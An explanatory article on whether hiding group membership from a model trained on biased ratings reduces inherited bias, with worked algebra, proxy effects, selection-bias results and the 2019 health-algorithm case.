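# Hiding group membership from a model trained on biased scores: what it prevents and what it costs

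## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations often train statistical models to predict scores that people gave, such as a manager's rating, a teacher's grade or a doctor's judgement of need. If those people marked one group lower than its members deserved, a model that predicts their scores well will tend to do the same. One response is to hide group membership from the model. This follows a rule that computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, or blindness, which says that a model is fair if it does not use group membership as an input.

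Suppose a firm wants help deciding whom to promote. It has several years of performance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and trains a model to predict an employee's rating from the rest of the personnel file. The managers rate women ten points lower than their work deserves. Nobody at the firm knows the size of this bias, though some people may suspect it exists. Should the firm include gender in the model's inputs?

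*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which analyses how US discrimination law applies to predictive models, suggests that training a model to predict a human judgement may be the most important way a designer unintentionally disadvantages a group. Its examples include manager assessments and customer ratings.

### Definitions

The group, A, is the protected category a person belongs to, such as sex or race. A = 1 marks the group whose scores are biased downward, here women. The features, X, are everything else the model receives: years of service, qualifications, sales and previous posts. The true outcome, Y, is how well the person does the job, which is what the firm wants to know. The recorded target, Y′, is the manager's rating, which is what the firm has on file. In this firm, Y′ = Y − 10A, ignoring random error.

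Often nobody observes Y. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives two standard examples. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records they have are of arrests and convictions. Health programmes want to find the patients with the greatest need, but the records they have are of spending.

Label bias is a systematic difference between Y′ and Y. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the term for any error in measuring the outcome, but here it means an error that depends on the group. *How to be fair?* (2024) uses the term in a similar way, modeling yes-or-no labels as flipping with a probability that depends on a person's group and true label. We use the narrower meaning because errors that affect everyone alike do much less harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if the recorded target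 differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, adding inputs generally improves predictions of the true outcome as well as the recorded one. For example, an erratic manager's errors average out over many employees, but a ten-point deduction from every woman's rating does not.

A blind model predicts from X alone, while an aware model predicts from X and A. A firm may build a blind model by choice or because it has no data on group membership. The model is the same either way, but a firm that has the data and withholds them from the model can still compare the scores of men and women. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "unawareness" only for deliberate omission.

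### What the model learns from ratings

Most models that predict a number learn by reducing squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and target. Take three employees whose files are identical as far as the model's inputs go, with ratings of 60, 66 and 84. The model has to give all three the same score. At 70, their average, the squared errors add up to 312. At 66, the middle rating, they add up to 360. No other number does as well as 70, and the same arithmetic holds for any set of people who share the same inputs: moving the prediction away from their average by some distance raises the mean squared error by the square of that distance. So, with enough data and a flexible enough model, training leads to

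f(v) = E[Y′ | V = v],

where V stands for whatever inputs the model receives and E[Y′ | V = v] is the average recorded target among people whose inputs equal v. For the aware model this average is E[Y′ | X, A]. For the blind model it is E[Y′ | X]. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* puts the idea without symbols: training sorts past workers into groups with similar job performance, and the prediction for an applicant is roughly the average performance of past workers in the same group.

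Real models only approximate these averages, and other measures of error produce different targets (absolute error produces the median). But the formula is a good guide to what a firm gets when it trains on ratings, and it does not include the true outcome Y. More data and better engineering bring the model closer to the average rating, even if the ratings are wrong.

### Where a group difference in scores comes from

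The group gap is the difference between a model's average scores for two groups. Suppose the firm's model scores women several points below men on average. The gap can have three sources.

The recorded target may be biased, as in the firm above. The features may be biased, so that they understate what members of one group can do. For example, a university that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict college grades brings in any bias those teachers have, even if the grades are accurate. Or the true outcome may differ between the groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a hypothetical workplace so hostile to women that they produce less there than men do. Accurate ratings would then show a real difference in performance, though the firm caused it. "Real" here means only that the measurement is right, not that the difference is innate or fair.

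The appendix to the same work turns this into an accounting identity. Write D(·) for the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's average. Let f be true productivity and g the measure that the designer records. Let h∘r be a score computed from the limited set of inputs r, and t∘r the score that comes out of training on actual data. Then

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)].

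The equation holds because everything on the right except D(t∘r) cancels. Its pieces are the real difference, the bias from the choice of target, the bias from the choice of inputs, and whatever imperfect training adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that men really outperform women by 2 points, and that the gap is 12 in managers' ratings, 9 in a score built on the available inputs, and 9.5 in the trained model's scores. The pieces are then 2, 10, −3 and 0.5. Hiding the group is a choice of inputs, so its effect falls in the third piece. The question is how much of the ten-point bias that piece can remove, and whether it also removes some of the real difference.

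Those numbers are harder to determine with real data. In three hypothetical firms, men average a rating of 70 and women 60 among employees with the same file. In the first, men and women do equally good work, but managers rate women ten points too low. In the second, the ratings are accurate, but the files count parental leave as years of service, so women have had less practice than men with the same recorded service. In the third, the files and ratings are both accurate, but a hostile workplace makes women perform worse. The three firms could have identical records of X, A and Y′, and the models trained on them could be identical too. But adding ten points to every woman's score would recover true performance only in the first firm.

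Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that any guarantee of fairness rests on an assumption about how the qualities a decision maker cares about (the "construct space") relate to the measurements (the "observed space"). One such assumption is that measurements are essentially accurate ("what you see is what you get"). Another is that the groups have similar abilities whatever the measurements show ("we're all equal"). *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) adds that the true outcome is typically unmeasurable, so we usually do not know whether it is the same for both groups and have to assume something about it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) prove a related limit in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Tests that use only the joint statistics of outcome, prediction and group cannot distinguish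 some situations, even though people might judge their fairness differently.

Evidence from outside the training data can settle the matter. The health records that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse contain both spending and a measure of patients' need, so one can check spending against need. The firm would need something similar, perhaps an output measure that managers don't influence. Without it, the choice of what to leave out of a model often rests on what they call "unverifiable assumptions".

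### Three claims about blindness

People usually present hiding the group as one idea, but it is easier to test as three claims, since each could be true while another is false.

One claim is that a blind model cannot represent a bias that depends on the group. If a man and a woman have identical files, a function of X alone gives them identical scores, so the model cannot take ten points off someone's score for being a woman. It could still take points off women indirectly if some of the features are proxies, meaning that they carry information about the group.

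The blind model's scores are then supposed to differ from the biased ratings, Y′. The firm wants them to be closer to true performance, Y, but scores can differ from the ratings without being any closer to the truth. Measuring error against Y′ cannot distinguish these cases. A proper test needs Y itself, or a simulation in which the researcher has set Y.

The remaining claim, which counts against blindness, is that a blind model cannot correct a bias either. Suppose an audit convinces the firm that its managers take ten points off women's ratings. To put the ten points back, some part of the process must use information about which employees are women. A blind model lacks that information, so it cannot add points for women as such, just as it cannot subtract them.

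### How the idea got its name

Researchers criticized the idea before it had its present name. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trace the objection in machine learning to papers from 2008 and 2010, which found that leaving out protected attributes does not generally prevent discrimination because other variables can encode them.

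The turning point was *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, dated November 2011 and published in 2012. Its appendix, a "catalog of evils", describes "fairness through blindness" as simply ignoring attributes such as sex or race, and says it can be defeated using redundant encodings, which are other data from which someone can work out the group. For example, the paper says that deleting the sex and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost certainly fails to hide that a user is gay, because an earlier study had found that the sexual preferences of a man's friends predict his own.

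Dwork and colleagues also raised a less discussed objection, that ignoring group membership can cause errors even when no proxy is involved. Their argument can be illustrated with a minority whose most talented students go into science and less talented students into finance, and a majority that does the opposite. An employer that looks for talent among finance students without knowing this will choose the wrong members of the minority, even if it hires the right number of them.

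The "awareness" in the title refers to a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. The paper requires people who are close on this measure to have similar chances of each outcome. This rule allows the measure to take account of group membership, and the paper gives the example of admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

The phrase "fairness through unawareness" was in print by October 2016, when Hardt and colleagues used it for a naive approach that is ineffective because other features can predict the protected attributes. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) gave a formal definition, under which an algorithm is fair if its decision process does not explicitly use the protected attributes. Any mapping from the remaining attributes to a prediction therefore qualifies. They present the definition as a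 baseline and immediately point out its shortcoming. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, give nearly the same definition and connect it with older arguments over "blind" policies in housing, education and criminal justice. They report mostly criticism of such policies, along with some studies in which blindness worked for particular tasks.

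Later papers disagree on whom to credit for the baseline. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose early work covered more than group membership. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 online workers in the US which facts about a defendant it is fair to use when predicting reoffending. For race, 21% thought it fair, compared with 95% for the number of prior offences. When the question added that race would make the prediction more accurate, the figure for race rose to 42%. On this view, group membership is one of many inputs that people may find unfair, and the objection to using it concerns the process, regardless of the resulting scores.

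By the 2020s, the textbook view was that blindness fails because other features reveal the group. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues go further, arguing that "blinding", as they call it, can leave every group worse off when the groups really do differ. Höltgen and Oliver have since accepted that blindness guarantees nothing, but they find that leaving the group out can narrow the difference in selection rates without necessarily reducing accuracy. They want designers who include it to give a reason.

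## What a model learns from a biased target when the group is hidden

A model trained on biased scores without seeing group membership learns some share of the bias. The share depends on how well the features predict who belongs to the group, and a few lines of algebra give the exact amount. The algebra also shows who is made worse off by the reduction in bias, and why an ordinary accuracy test makes hiding the group look like a mistake.

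### What each model learns

Take the firm whose managers underrate women. Let m(x) be the average true performance of employees whose features equal x, and suppose that it is the same for both groups, so that a man and a woman with identical files do equally good work on average. The managers take b points off every woman's rating:

Y′ = m(X) − bA + noise.

The noise averages zero whatever a person's file and gender. It covers luck at work as well as inconsistent marking.

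In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) study a more general version, in which the true and measured outcomes can each depend on the group in any way. For hiring, they use performance reviews as the measured outcome, partly because "the potential for bias is so obvious". The simpler version is enough to show what hiding the group does.

Both models learn average ratings, and the aware model averages men and women separately. Among men with features x the average rating is m(x), and among women it is m(x) − b. The aware model therefore learns

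m(x) − b·a,

where a is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. This is the managers' deduction, copied exactly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give a medical example. They trained a model on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes, with the patient's age, body mass index and race as inputs, and compared its scores with a better measure that also counted blood tests. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Knowing the patients' race did not help, because the error was in the diagnoses.

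The blind model has to average men and women with the same features together. Write π(x) for the proportion of women among employees with features x. Their average rating is

π(x)·(m(x) − b) + (1 − π(x))·m(x) = m(x) − b·π(x).

For example, suppose ten employees have identical files and true performance of 70. Managers rate the seven men at 70 and the three women at 60, so the average rating is 67. The blind model gives all ten a score of 67, which is three points too low for the men as well as the women.

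*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) describes blindness as preventing a model from learning "direct bias" but not "indirect bias", which enters through features related to the group. In these formulas the direct bias is b·a and the indirect bias is b·π(x). The indirect term is present even if no feature is related to gender, because π(x) is then the proportion of women in the firm.

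### How much of the gap survives

Bias contributes b points to the gap between men's and women's scores in the aware model. In the blind model, it contributes b times the difference between women's average π(X) and men's.

That difference has a simpler form. Let p be the proportion of women in the firm. An employee with features x is a woman with probability π(x), so averaging π(X) over women alone gives E[π(X)²]/p. The same reasoning for men gives (p − E[π(X)²])/(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

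(E[π(X)²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = Var(π(X)) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the variance of A, so the fraction is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain, known as R². It is 0 when the files contain no information about gender and 1 when they reveal it completely. The part of the group gap that comes from bias therefore shrinks from b to b·R².

A firm that has data on gender can estimate R² by training a second model to predict gender from the file. It can't estimate b this way, but it can estimate what proportion of any bias the first model would learn.

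Changes that make a model better at predicting ratings can also make it better at reproducing the managers' deduction. Adding features can raise R² but never lower it, so a model given more features can reproduce more of the bias. A more flexible model can do the same, because a linear regression picks up only the part of π(x) that is linear in the features, while a model that finds combinations of features may recover the rest.

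### A worked example

Suppose b is 10, half the employees are women, and the only feature in the file that carries information about gender is whether the person has ever worked in customer support. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men have, then women make up 80% of the people with support experience and 20% of the people without it. The blind model takes 8 points off everyone with support experience and 2 points off everyone else.

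| Employee | Share of staff | Aware model's deduction | Blind model's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with support experience | 40% | 10 | 8 |
| Woman without it | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Man with support experience | 10% | 0 | 8 |
| Man without it | 40% | 0 | 2 |

Women lose 6.8 points on average and men lose 3.2, so the gap between them is 3.6 of the original 10 points. The formula gives the same answer. π(X) is 0.8 for half the staff and 0.2 for the other half, so its variance is 0.09, and 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

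Hiding the group shifted part of the managers' deduction from women to men. Women gained 3.2 points on average and men lost 3.2, which narrowed the gap. The average deduction across the firm is still 5 points per employee, because the average of π(X) is always p.

Men with support experience lose 8 points that no manager deducted. They now score 6 points below women without support experience who do equally good work. Most women gain little, because four out of five still lose 8 of the original 10 points.

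### Two accuracy tests with opposite results

Suppose we could compare each model's scores with employees' true expected performance, m(x). The aware model is wrong by 10 points for women and right for men, so its mean squared error is (100 + 0)/2 = 50. The blind model is wrong by 8 points for half the staff and by 2 for the other half, so hiding gender lowers the error by 16, to (64 + 4)/2 = 34.

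The firm can't run that test because it has only the ratings. The aware model's error against the expected rating, m(x) − 10A, is 0. The blind model's predictions are 2 points too high for women with support experience and 8 points too high for women without it. They are 8 points too low for men with support experience and 2 points too low for men without it. The blind model's mean squared error against the expected rating is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16.

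| Measured against | Aware model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| True expected performance | 50 | 34 |
| Expected biased rating | 0 | 16 |

The two differences, both 16 here, are equal for any b and any features. Against the truth, the aware model's error is b²p and the blind model's is b²E[π(X)²], so the difference is b²(p − E[π(X)²]). Against the biased ratings, the blind model's error is the average of b²(A − π(X))², which equals the same expression. It also equals b²p(1 − p)(1 − R²), which here is 100 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 16. Random variation in actual ratings or actual performance raises both models' errors equally, so it doesn't change the difference.

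Data scientists usually choose between models by testing them on records held back from training. Here those records are the biased ratings, so the aware model will do better on the test, by exactly as much as the blind model is better at predicting what the firm cares about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general theorem which implies that leaving gender out brings the predictions closer to the true outcome here, because that outcome is unrelated to gender once the features are fixed.

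### Losing points equally

The blind model's error of 34 has two parts. The average deduction of 5 points contributes 25. The other 9 arises because people with support experience lose 3 points more than average and the rest lose 3 fewer.

If support experience were unrelated to gender, every pool of similar employees would be half women, so π(x) would be 0.5 throughout. The blind model would take 5 points off everyone, leaving only the error of 25 and no gap due to bias. If all women and no men had support experience, the blind model would take 10 points off women and none off men. Its predictions would then match the aware model's, with the same error of 50.

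An equal deduction doesn't matter if the firm uses the scores only to rank people. In the hiring example of Rambachan and colleagues, the employer has a fixed number of openings. Taking 5 points off every applicant's score leaves the order unchanged, so the same people get the jobs.

But suppose the firm promotes everyone who scores at least 70. With accurate ratings, anyone with expected performance of 70 would be promoted. Under the aware model, a man still needs 70, but a woman needs 80. Under a blind model with uninformative features, everyone needs 75, so women between 75 and 80 gain promotions they would not get under the aware model, and men between 70 and 75 lose them. If the blind model includes the support feature, people who have worked in support need 78 and everyone else needs 72. Many women between 70 and 75 still miss promotions they would have received with accurate ratings,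 even where the gap has vanished.

If the firm learned the size of the bias, it could lower the cut-off by 5 points, or equivalently add 5 points to every score, without knowing who is a woman. Adding the points would correct every score if the features were uninformative, but with the support feature it would reduce the error from 34 to 9 and leave the 3.6-point gap.

The blind model also distorts rankings within a group, which the aware model does not. If the managers take the same 10 points off every woman, the aware model still ranks women correctly among themselves, and men too. The blind model scores a woman with support experience 6 points too low compared with a woman without it. Rambachan and colleagues consider accurate rankings within each group very important, because a decision maker who knows about the bias can then set a different threshold for each group. A firm that plans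 to use one list and one threshold can't use the rankings this way.

### When the difference is real

Now suppose the ratings are accurate and women perform 10 points below men with the same file, as in the firm with the hostile workplace. Both models are unchanged, but the aware model's error against true performance is 0 and the blind model's is 16. The blind model overrates women by 3.2 points on average and underrates men by the same amount.

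Mixed cases follow the same pattern. Let d be the real difference and b the bias, so that managers rate women d + b points below men with the same file. Working through the squares as before, the aware model's error exceeds the blind model's by

(b² − d²)·(p − E[π(X)²]).

The second factor is zero when the features reveal gender completely and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the blind scores in this model are closer to the truth if the bias is larger than the real difference, and further from it if the bias is smaller. If 5 of the 10 points are bias and 5 are real, the two models tie, with an error of 12.5 each. Whether hiding gender improves accuracy therefore depends on the relative sizes of the bias and the real difference, which the firm's own records can't separate.

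### Simulations and experiments

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, used simulated data to test what happens when group membership is hidden from a model, so they knew the true outcomes. Their example is a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy but has records only of who repaid on time. Bank clerks are more lenient with men about deadlines, so the records make women look less reliable than they are. The applicants' other features are unrelated to gender.

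The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with and without gender as an input, and increased the bias step by step. The aware model became less accurate about true creditworthiness and treated women increasingly unfairly. The blind model fully removed the unfairness. Baumann and colleagues explain that a model with unbiased features and no access to gender cannot capture the disparity in the records. Here, π(x) is the same for everyone.

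In a second version, the women really were less likely to repay, because of factors such as lower incomes. Hiding gender again led the model to accept men and women at equal rates. The records in the two versions look much alike, but the equal rates reflect people's true likelihood of repaying only in the first. The researchers conclude that hiding group membership works against biased labels in "some very particular cases" but is not an effective remedy in general.

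Real features usually carry information about the group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) varied both the bias and the features in seven real datasets. They changed a fraction f of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as a high income, to unfavourable ones. Then they trained models without the group as an input and tested them on unaltered records.

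The formula changes slightly for yes/no labels. If q(x) is the true probability of a favourable outcome, the aware model learns q(x)·(1 − f) for the disadvantaged group, and the blind model learns q(x)·(1 − f·π(x)) for everyone. The damage to the disadvantaged group should again depend on how well the features reveal membership, which Ceccon and colleagues measured with the AUC. This is the probability that a classifier working from the features scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

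The table shows results for five of the eight combinations of dataset and group. The gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate (the proportion of people with a favourable true label for whom the model also predicts a favourable label) minus the disadvantaged group's.

| Dataset and group | How well features reveal the group (AUC) | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with all favourable labels changed |
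|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. In both datasets, no member of the disadvantaged group had a favourable label in the training records, and the model's treatment of the groups differed about as much as before.

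These datasets differ in many ways besides their features, including the size of the disadvantaged group, which is 11% of Folktables and 46% of the X-ray data, so a better test is to change the features within one dataset. When the researchers removed the features most closely related to the group, one at a time, the changed labels had less and less effect on the gap. The effect shrank faster in Adult, whose features initially contained more information about the group.

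Their results also show the deduction spreading to the advantaged group. In Folktables, Compas and German credit, where the features predict group membership least well, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as the researchers changed more of the disadvantaged group's labels. In Adult and the X-ray data, the rate stayed about the same because the models could distinguish the group with the worse labels.

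### When bias decides which cases get recorded

So far, every employee has had a rating, and the bias has been in that rating. Bias can also determine who has a record at all. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a firm learns how well someone works only if it hires them. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) show that this kind of bias can have the opposite effect on a model from bias in the ratings.

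Their main example is police searches. An officer sees a pedestrian's recorded characteristics X, such as age and location, and their race A, with A = 1 for Black pedestrians. The officer also sees things that never enter the data, such as nervous behaviour, which they call U. Let Y be 1 if the person is carrying contraband. A search costs the officer c, and an officer biased against Black people gets an extra benefit τ from searching them. The officer therefore searches whenever

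E[Y | X, U, A] ≥ c − τA.

A larger τ means that the officer needs less suspicion to search a Black person. The data show whether someone had contraband only if the officer searched them. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers honestly report what they find, so search results have no label bias.

As an invented illustration of the model, suppose half of a group of Black pedestrians with identical recorded characteristics behave nervously, and 30% of these carry contraband. The other half are calm, and 10% of them carry contraband, so the true rate for the group is 20%. Unbiased officers search anyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, so they search only the nervous half. Biased officers lower the threshold to 10% for Black people, so they search the whole group.

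An analyst could train a model on these records in three ways. The model could predict whether a search finds contraband, using only the people officers searched. It could predict whether officers search someone, using everyone they stopped. Or it could predict whether officers both search someone and find contraband, again using everyone they stopped, which treats people they did not search as innocent.

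| What the model predicts | Score for Black pedestrians, unbiased officers | Score for Black pedestrians, biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 30% | 20% |
| A search | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband | 15% | 20% |

A high score is bad for the pedestrian here because it makes a search more likely. White pedestrians with the same characteristics and behaviour get the scores in the middle column in both cases, because the threshold for them doesn't change.

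The model that predicts contraband among people searched becomes more favourable to Black pedestrians when officers are more biased against them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Unbiased officers search people who look suspicious in ways that the data don't show, so the people they search are more likely to carry contraband than their records suggest. Biased officers are less selective about Black people, so more of the Black people they search are innocent. In this example they search every Black pedestrian, and the model correctly estimates the rate for Black pedestrians at 20% but still overestimates the rate for white ones.

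The other two models become less favourable to Black pedestrians, which the researchers call bias inheritance, because the officers' bias changes the label itself. When the model predicts searches, an extra search counts directly against the group. When it predicts successful searches, extra searches find contraband that would have gone unnoticed on a white pedestrian. The researchers prove that the scores move in these directions, or do not change, for any distribution of X and U. The results also hold when there is some random error in the officers' judgement of risk.

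Reversal also occurs in hiring, although there a biased manager creates fewer records for the disadvantaged group. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they seem exceptionally promising, those hired will be more productive than their résumés suggest. A model that predicts productivity from the résumés of past hires will then overrate Black applicants. Its predictions become less accurate as the bias grows, but the errors favour these applicants. If managers also underrate the Black workers they hire, the two biases push the predictions in opposite directions, and the net effect could favour or disadvantage Black applicants.

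Rambachan and Roth tested the three models on records of New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as information the analyst lacks. They used half of these records to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. In the other half, they treated a search as if it had never happened when the person's estimated chance was below a threshold, which they set lower for Black people to simulate bias. They always kept half of these searches, while the proportion of Black people among those searched ranged from 80% to 95%.

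The simulation's results matched the theory. As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black people landed in the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted contraband among people searched, and more did when it predicted searches or successful searches. The match is slightly indirect because the simulation differed from the theory in two ways. It kept the total number of searches fixed, so a lower threshold for searching Black people meant a higher one for white people, whereas the white threshold stays constant in the theory. It also counted who ranked in the top half of predicted risk rather than who exceeded a fixed cut-off.

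*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests the opposite. It examined an Asian microloan company whose staff favoured women. The company approved every applicant for one month, so the researchers could see how applicants the staff would have turned down repaid their loans. They then trained a model on approved loans. Among applicants who would repay, the model approved women at a rate 7.49 percentage points higher than men. The researchers then simulated staff without the bias and retrained the model.

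If favouritism lets in weaker female borrowers, then under reversal the model should be too hard on women, and the gap in their favour should widen once the bias is removed. Instead, it narrowed to 5.57 points. Removing only the staff's plain preference for women, the kind of bias that Rambachan and Roth model, narrowed it to 6.20. So the model seems to have inherited some of the bias, although it learned from repayments and not from the staff's decisions. The evidence is indirect, because the real staff had rejected some borrowers, and the researchers had to fill in those borrowers' repayment records by matching them with similar people. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) stress, in the *Management Science* version of *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, that even a model with no fairness adjustments was less biased than the staff. In the 2021 figures, the staff's own gap was 9.69 points.

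### Selective records and a hidden group

All the models in the New York simulation had race as an input. Rambachan and Roth also consider what happens if the law forbids this. If the other features reveal race completely, a model trained on search results without race as an input reverses the officers' bias just as a model with it does. Here the proxies help the disadvantaged group, contrary to the usual worry about them.

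If the features only partly reveal race, the effect can favor either group. Suppose 90% of white pedestrians are in the north of a city and 90% of Black pedestrians are in the south. Officers become more biased and search more Black people on weak suspicion. Extra searches in the south lower the predicted risk for people there, who are mostly Black. But if the extra searches happen in the north, they lower the predicted risk there, so the officers' growing bias against Black people mainly benefits white people. Rambachan and Roth note that the same ambiguity affects the models that predict searches and successful searches.

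Biased ratings can also lead a blind model to favour the women they underrate. If managers take the same number of points, b, off every woman, the surviving gap is b times a share that can't be negative, so the blind model never favours women. But it can if managers underrate only some women. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women work outside customer support, and managers underrate only those women, by 10 points. The blind model takes 2 points off everyone without support experience. This lowers men's scores by 1.6 points on average and women's by 0.4, so women come out 1.2 points ahead. An aware model trained on the same ratings would put them 2 points behind.

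## How the group returns through other features

The blind model in the worked example took more points off people who had worked in customer support, although support work gave no information about job performance. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the target, the features correlated with that variable pick up part of its effect.

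### A false penalty

Suppose that support experience is actually useful and makes an employee 4 points better. The managers still take 10 points off every woman. With X = 1 for people who have the experience and X = 0 for everyone else, the ratings follow

Y′ = α + βX − bA + noise,

where β is 4 and b is 10. With enough data, a linear regression that includes gender finds both numbers. To see what happens without gender, write gender itself as a regression on the feature:

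A = γ + δX + u.

Here δ is the slope of group on feature. For a yes/no feature, it is the proportion of women among people who have the feature minus the proportion among people who don't, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The leftover part, u, is uncorrelated with X. Substituting for A gives

Y′ = (α − bγ) + (β − bδ)X + (noise − bu).

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with X, so a regression of ratings on support experience alone gives a slope of β − bδ. In the firm, that is 4 − 10 × 0.6 = −2, so the model takes 2 points off people for experience that makes them 4 points better.

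Anyone reading the model's coefficients could conclude that support work makes people worse employees. If the experience were worth 6 points, its coefficient would be zero and it would look irrelevant. A feature that is more common among men has a negative δ, so the model adds a false bonus for it.

With several features, each feature's δ is its coefficient in a regression of gender on all of them, so its penalty depends on which other features are in the file. If the firm deletes support experience but keeps a record of evening shifts, which are worked mostly by support staff, the model will move much of the penalty to evening shifts. More flexible models also do this, usually without producing a coefficient that anyone could inspect.

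*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) explains proxies as a form of omitted-variable bias. Economists who study cause and effect usually correct this bias by adding the missing variable. Adding gender to the firm's model would restore the 4 points for support experience, but it would also take 10 points off every woman's score.

Ghili and colleagues look for the false penalties by comparing people within one group. The aware model scores a woman with support experience 4 points higher than an otherwise identical woman without it, while the blind model scores her 2 points lower. They treat this kind of reversal as a sign of "latent discrimination", and propose training the model with group membership included and masking it afterwards. The test relies on the aware model ranking people correctly within each group. It does so if managers take the same number of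 points off every woman, but not if they underrate only some women.

Bias can also be in the features themselves. *Fair Clustering* (Bayer, Plečko and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of predicting salary from occupation, where gender affects salary both directly and through occupation. A model that isn't given gender still learns the whole effect that runs through occupation and part of the direct effect.

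They contrast this with clustering, which sorts people into groups of similar individuals without predicting any target. Leaving out gender does remove its direct effect in clustering. The algorithm isn't trained to predict biased salaries, so it isn't rewarded for reconstructing gender from occupation.

### A health algorithm that did not receive race

The best-known real case involves a US algorithm for finding patients who need extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, data that researchers rarely have for a commercial product. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the US each year.

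Hospitals use the scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the others above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year as a proxy for need.

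The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. Around the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

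An accurate prediction of spending underestimates how ill Black patients are, because they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm still looked fair as a prediction of spending, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

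This could happen without the algorithm inferring who was Black. Someone who saw fewer specialists last year has lower past costs, and past costs help predict future ones. This is the other route Bayer and colleagues describe, in which the feature already contains the difference. At the same score, Black patients cost slightly more than white patients, so it is far from clear that adding race to the inputs would have lowered Black patients' scores. Hiding race did little or nothing to keep the spending difference out of the scores.

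To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital would have to predict. A more realistic experiment compared three new models that were trained without race and differed only in the target they predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

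| Target | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training on a better target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, with race hidden from the model throughout. The gain was much smaller than in the simulated swaps. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias by changing the label, without new statistical techniques for separating the features from race.

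The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, still without race as an input, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What has changed since 2019

Optum, which made the algorithm, told reporters that the study confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. Other companies started checking their own products. Milliman (2020), which sells a competing risk score, tested its models on Medicare records because of the same concern about racial bias.

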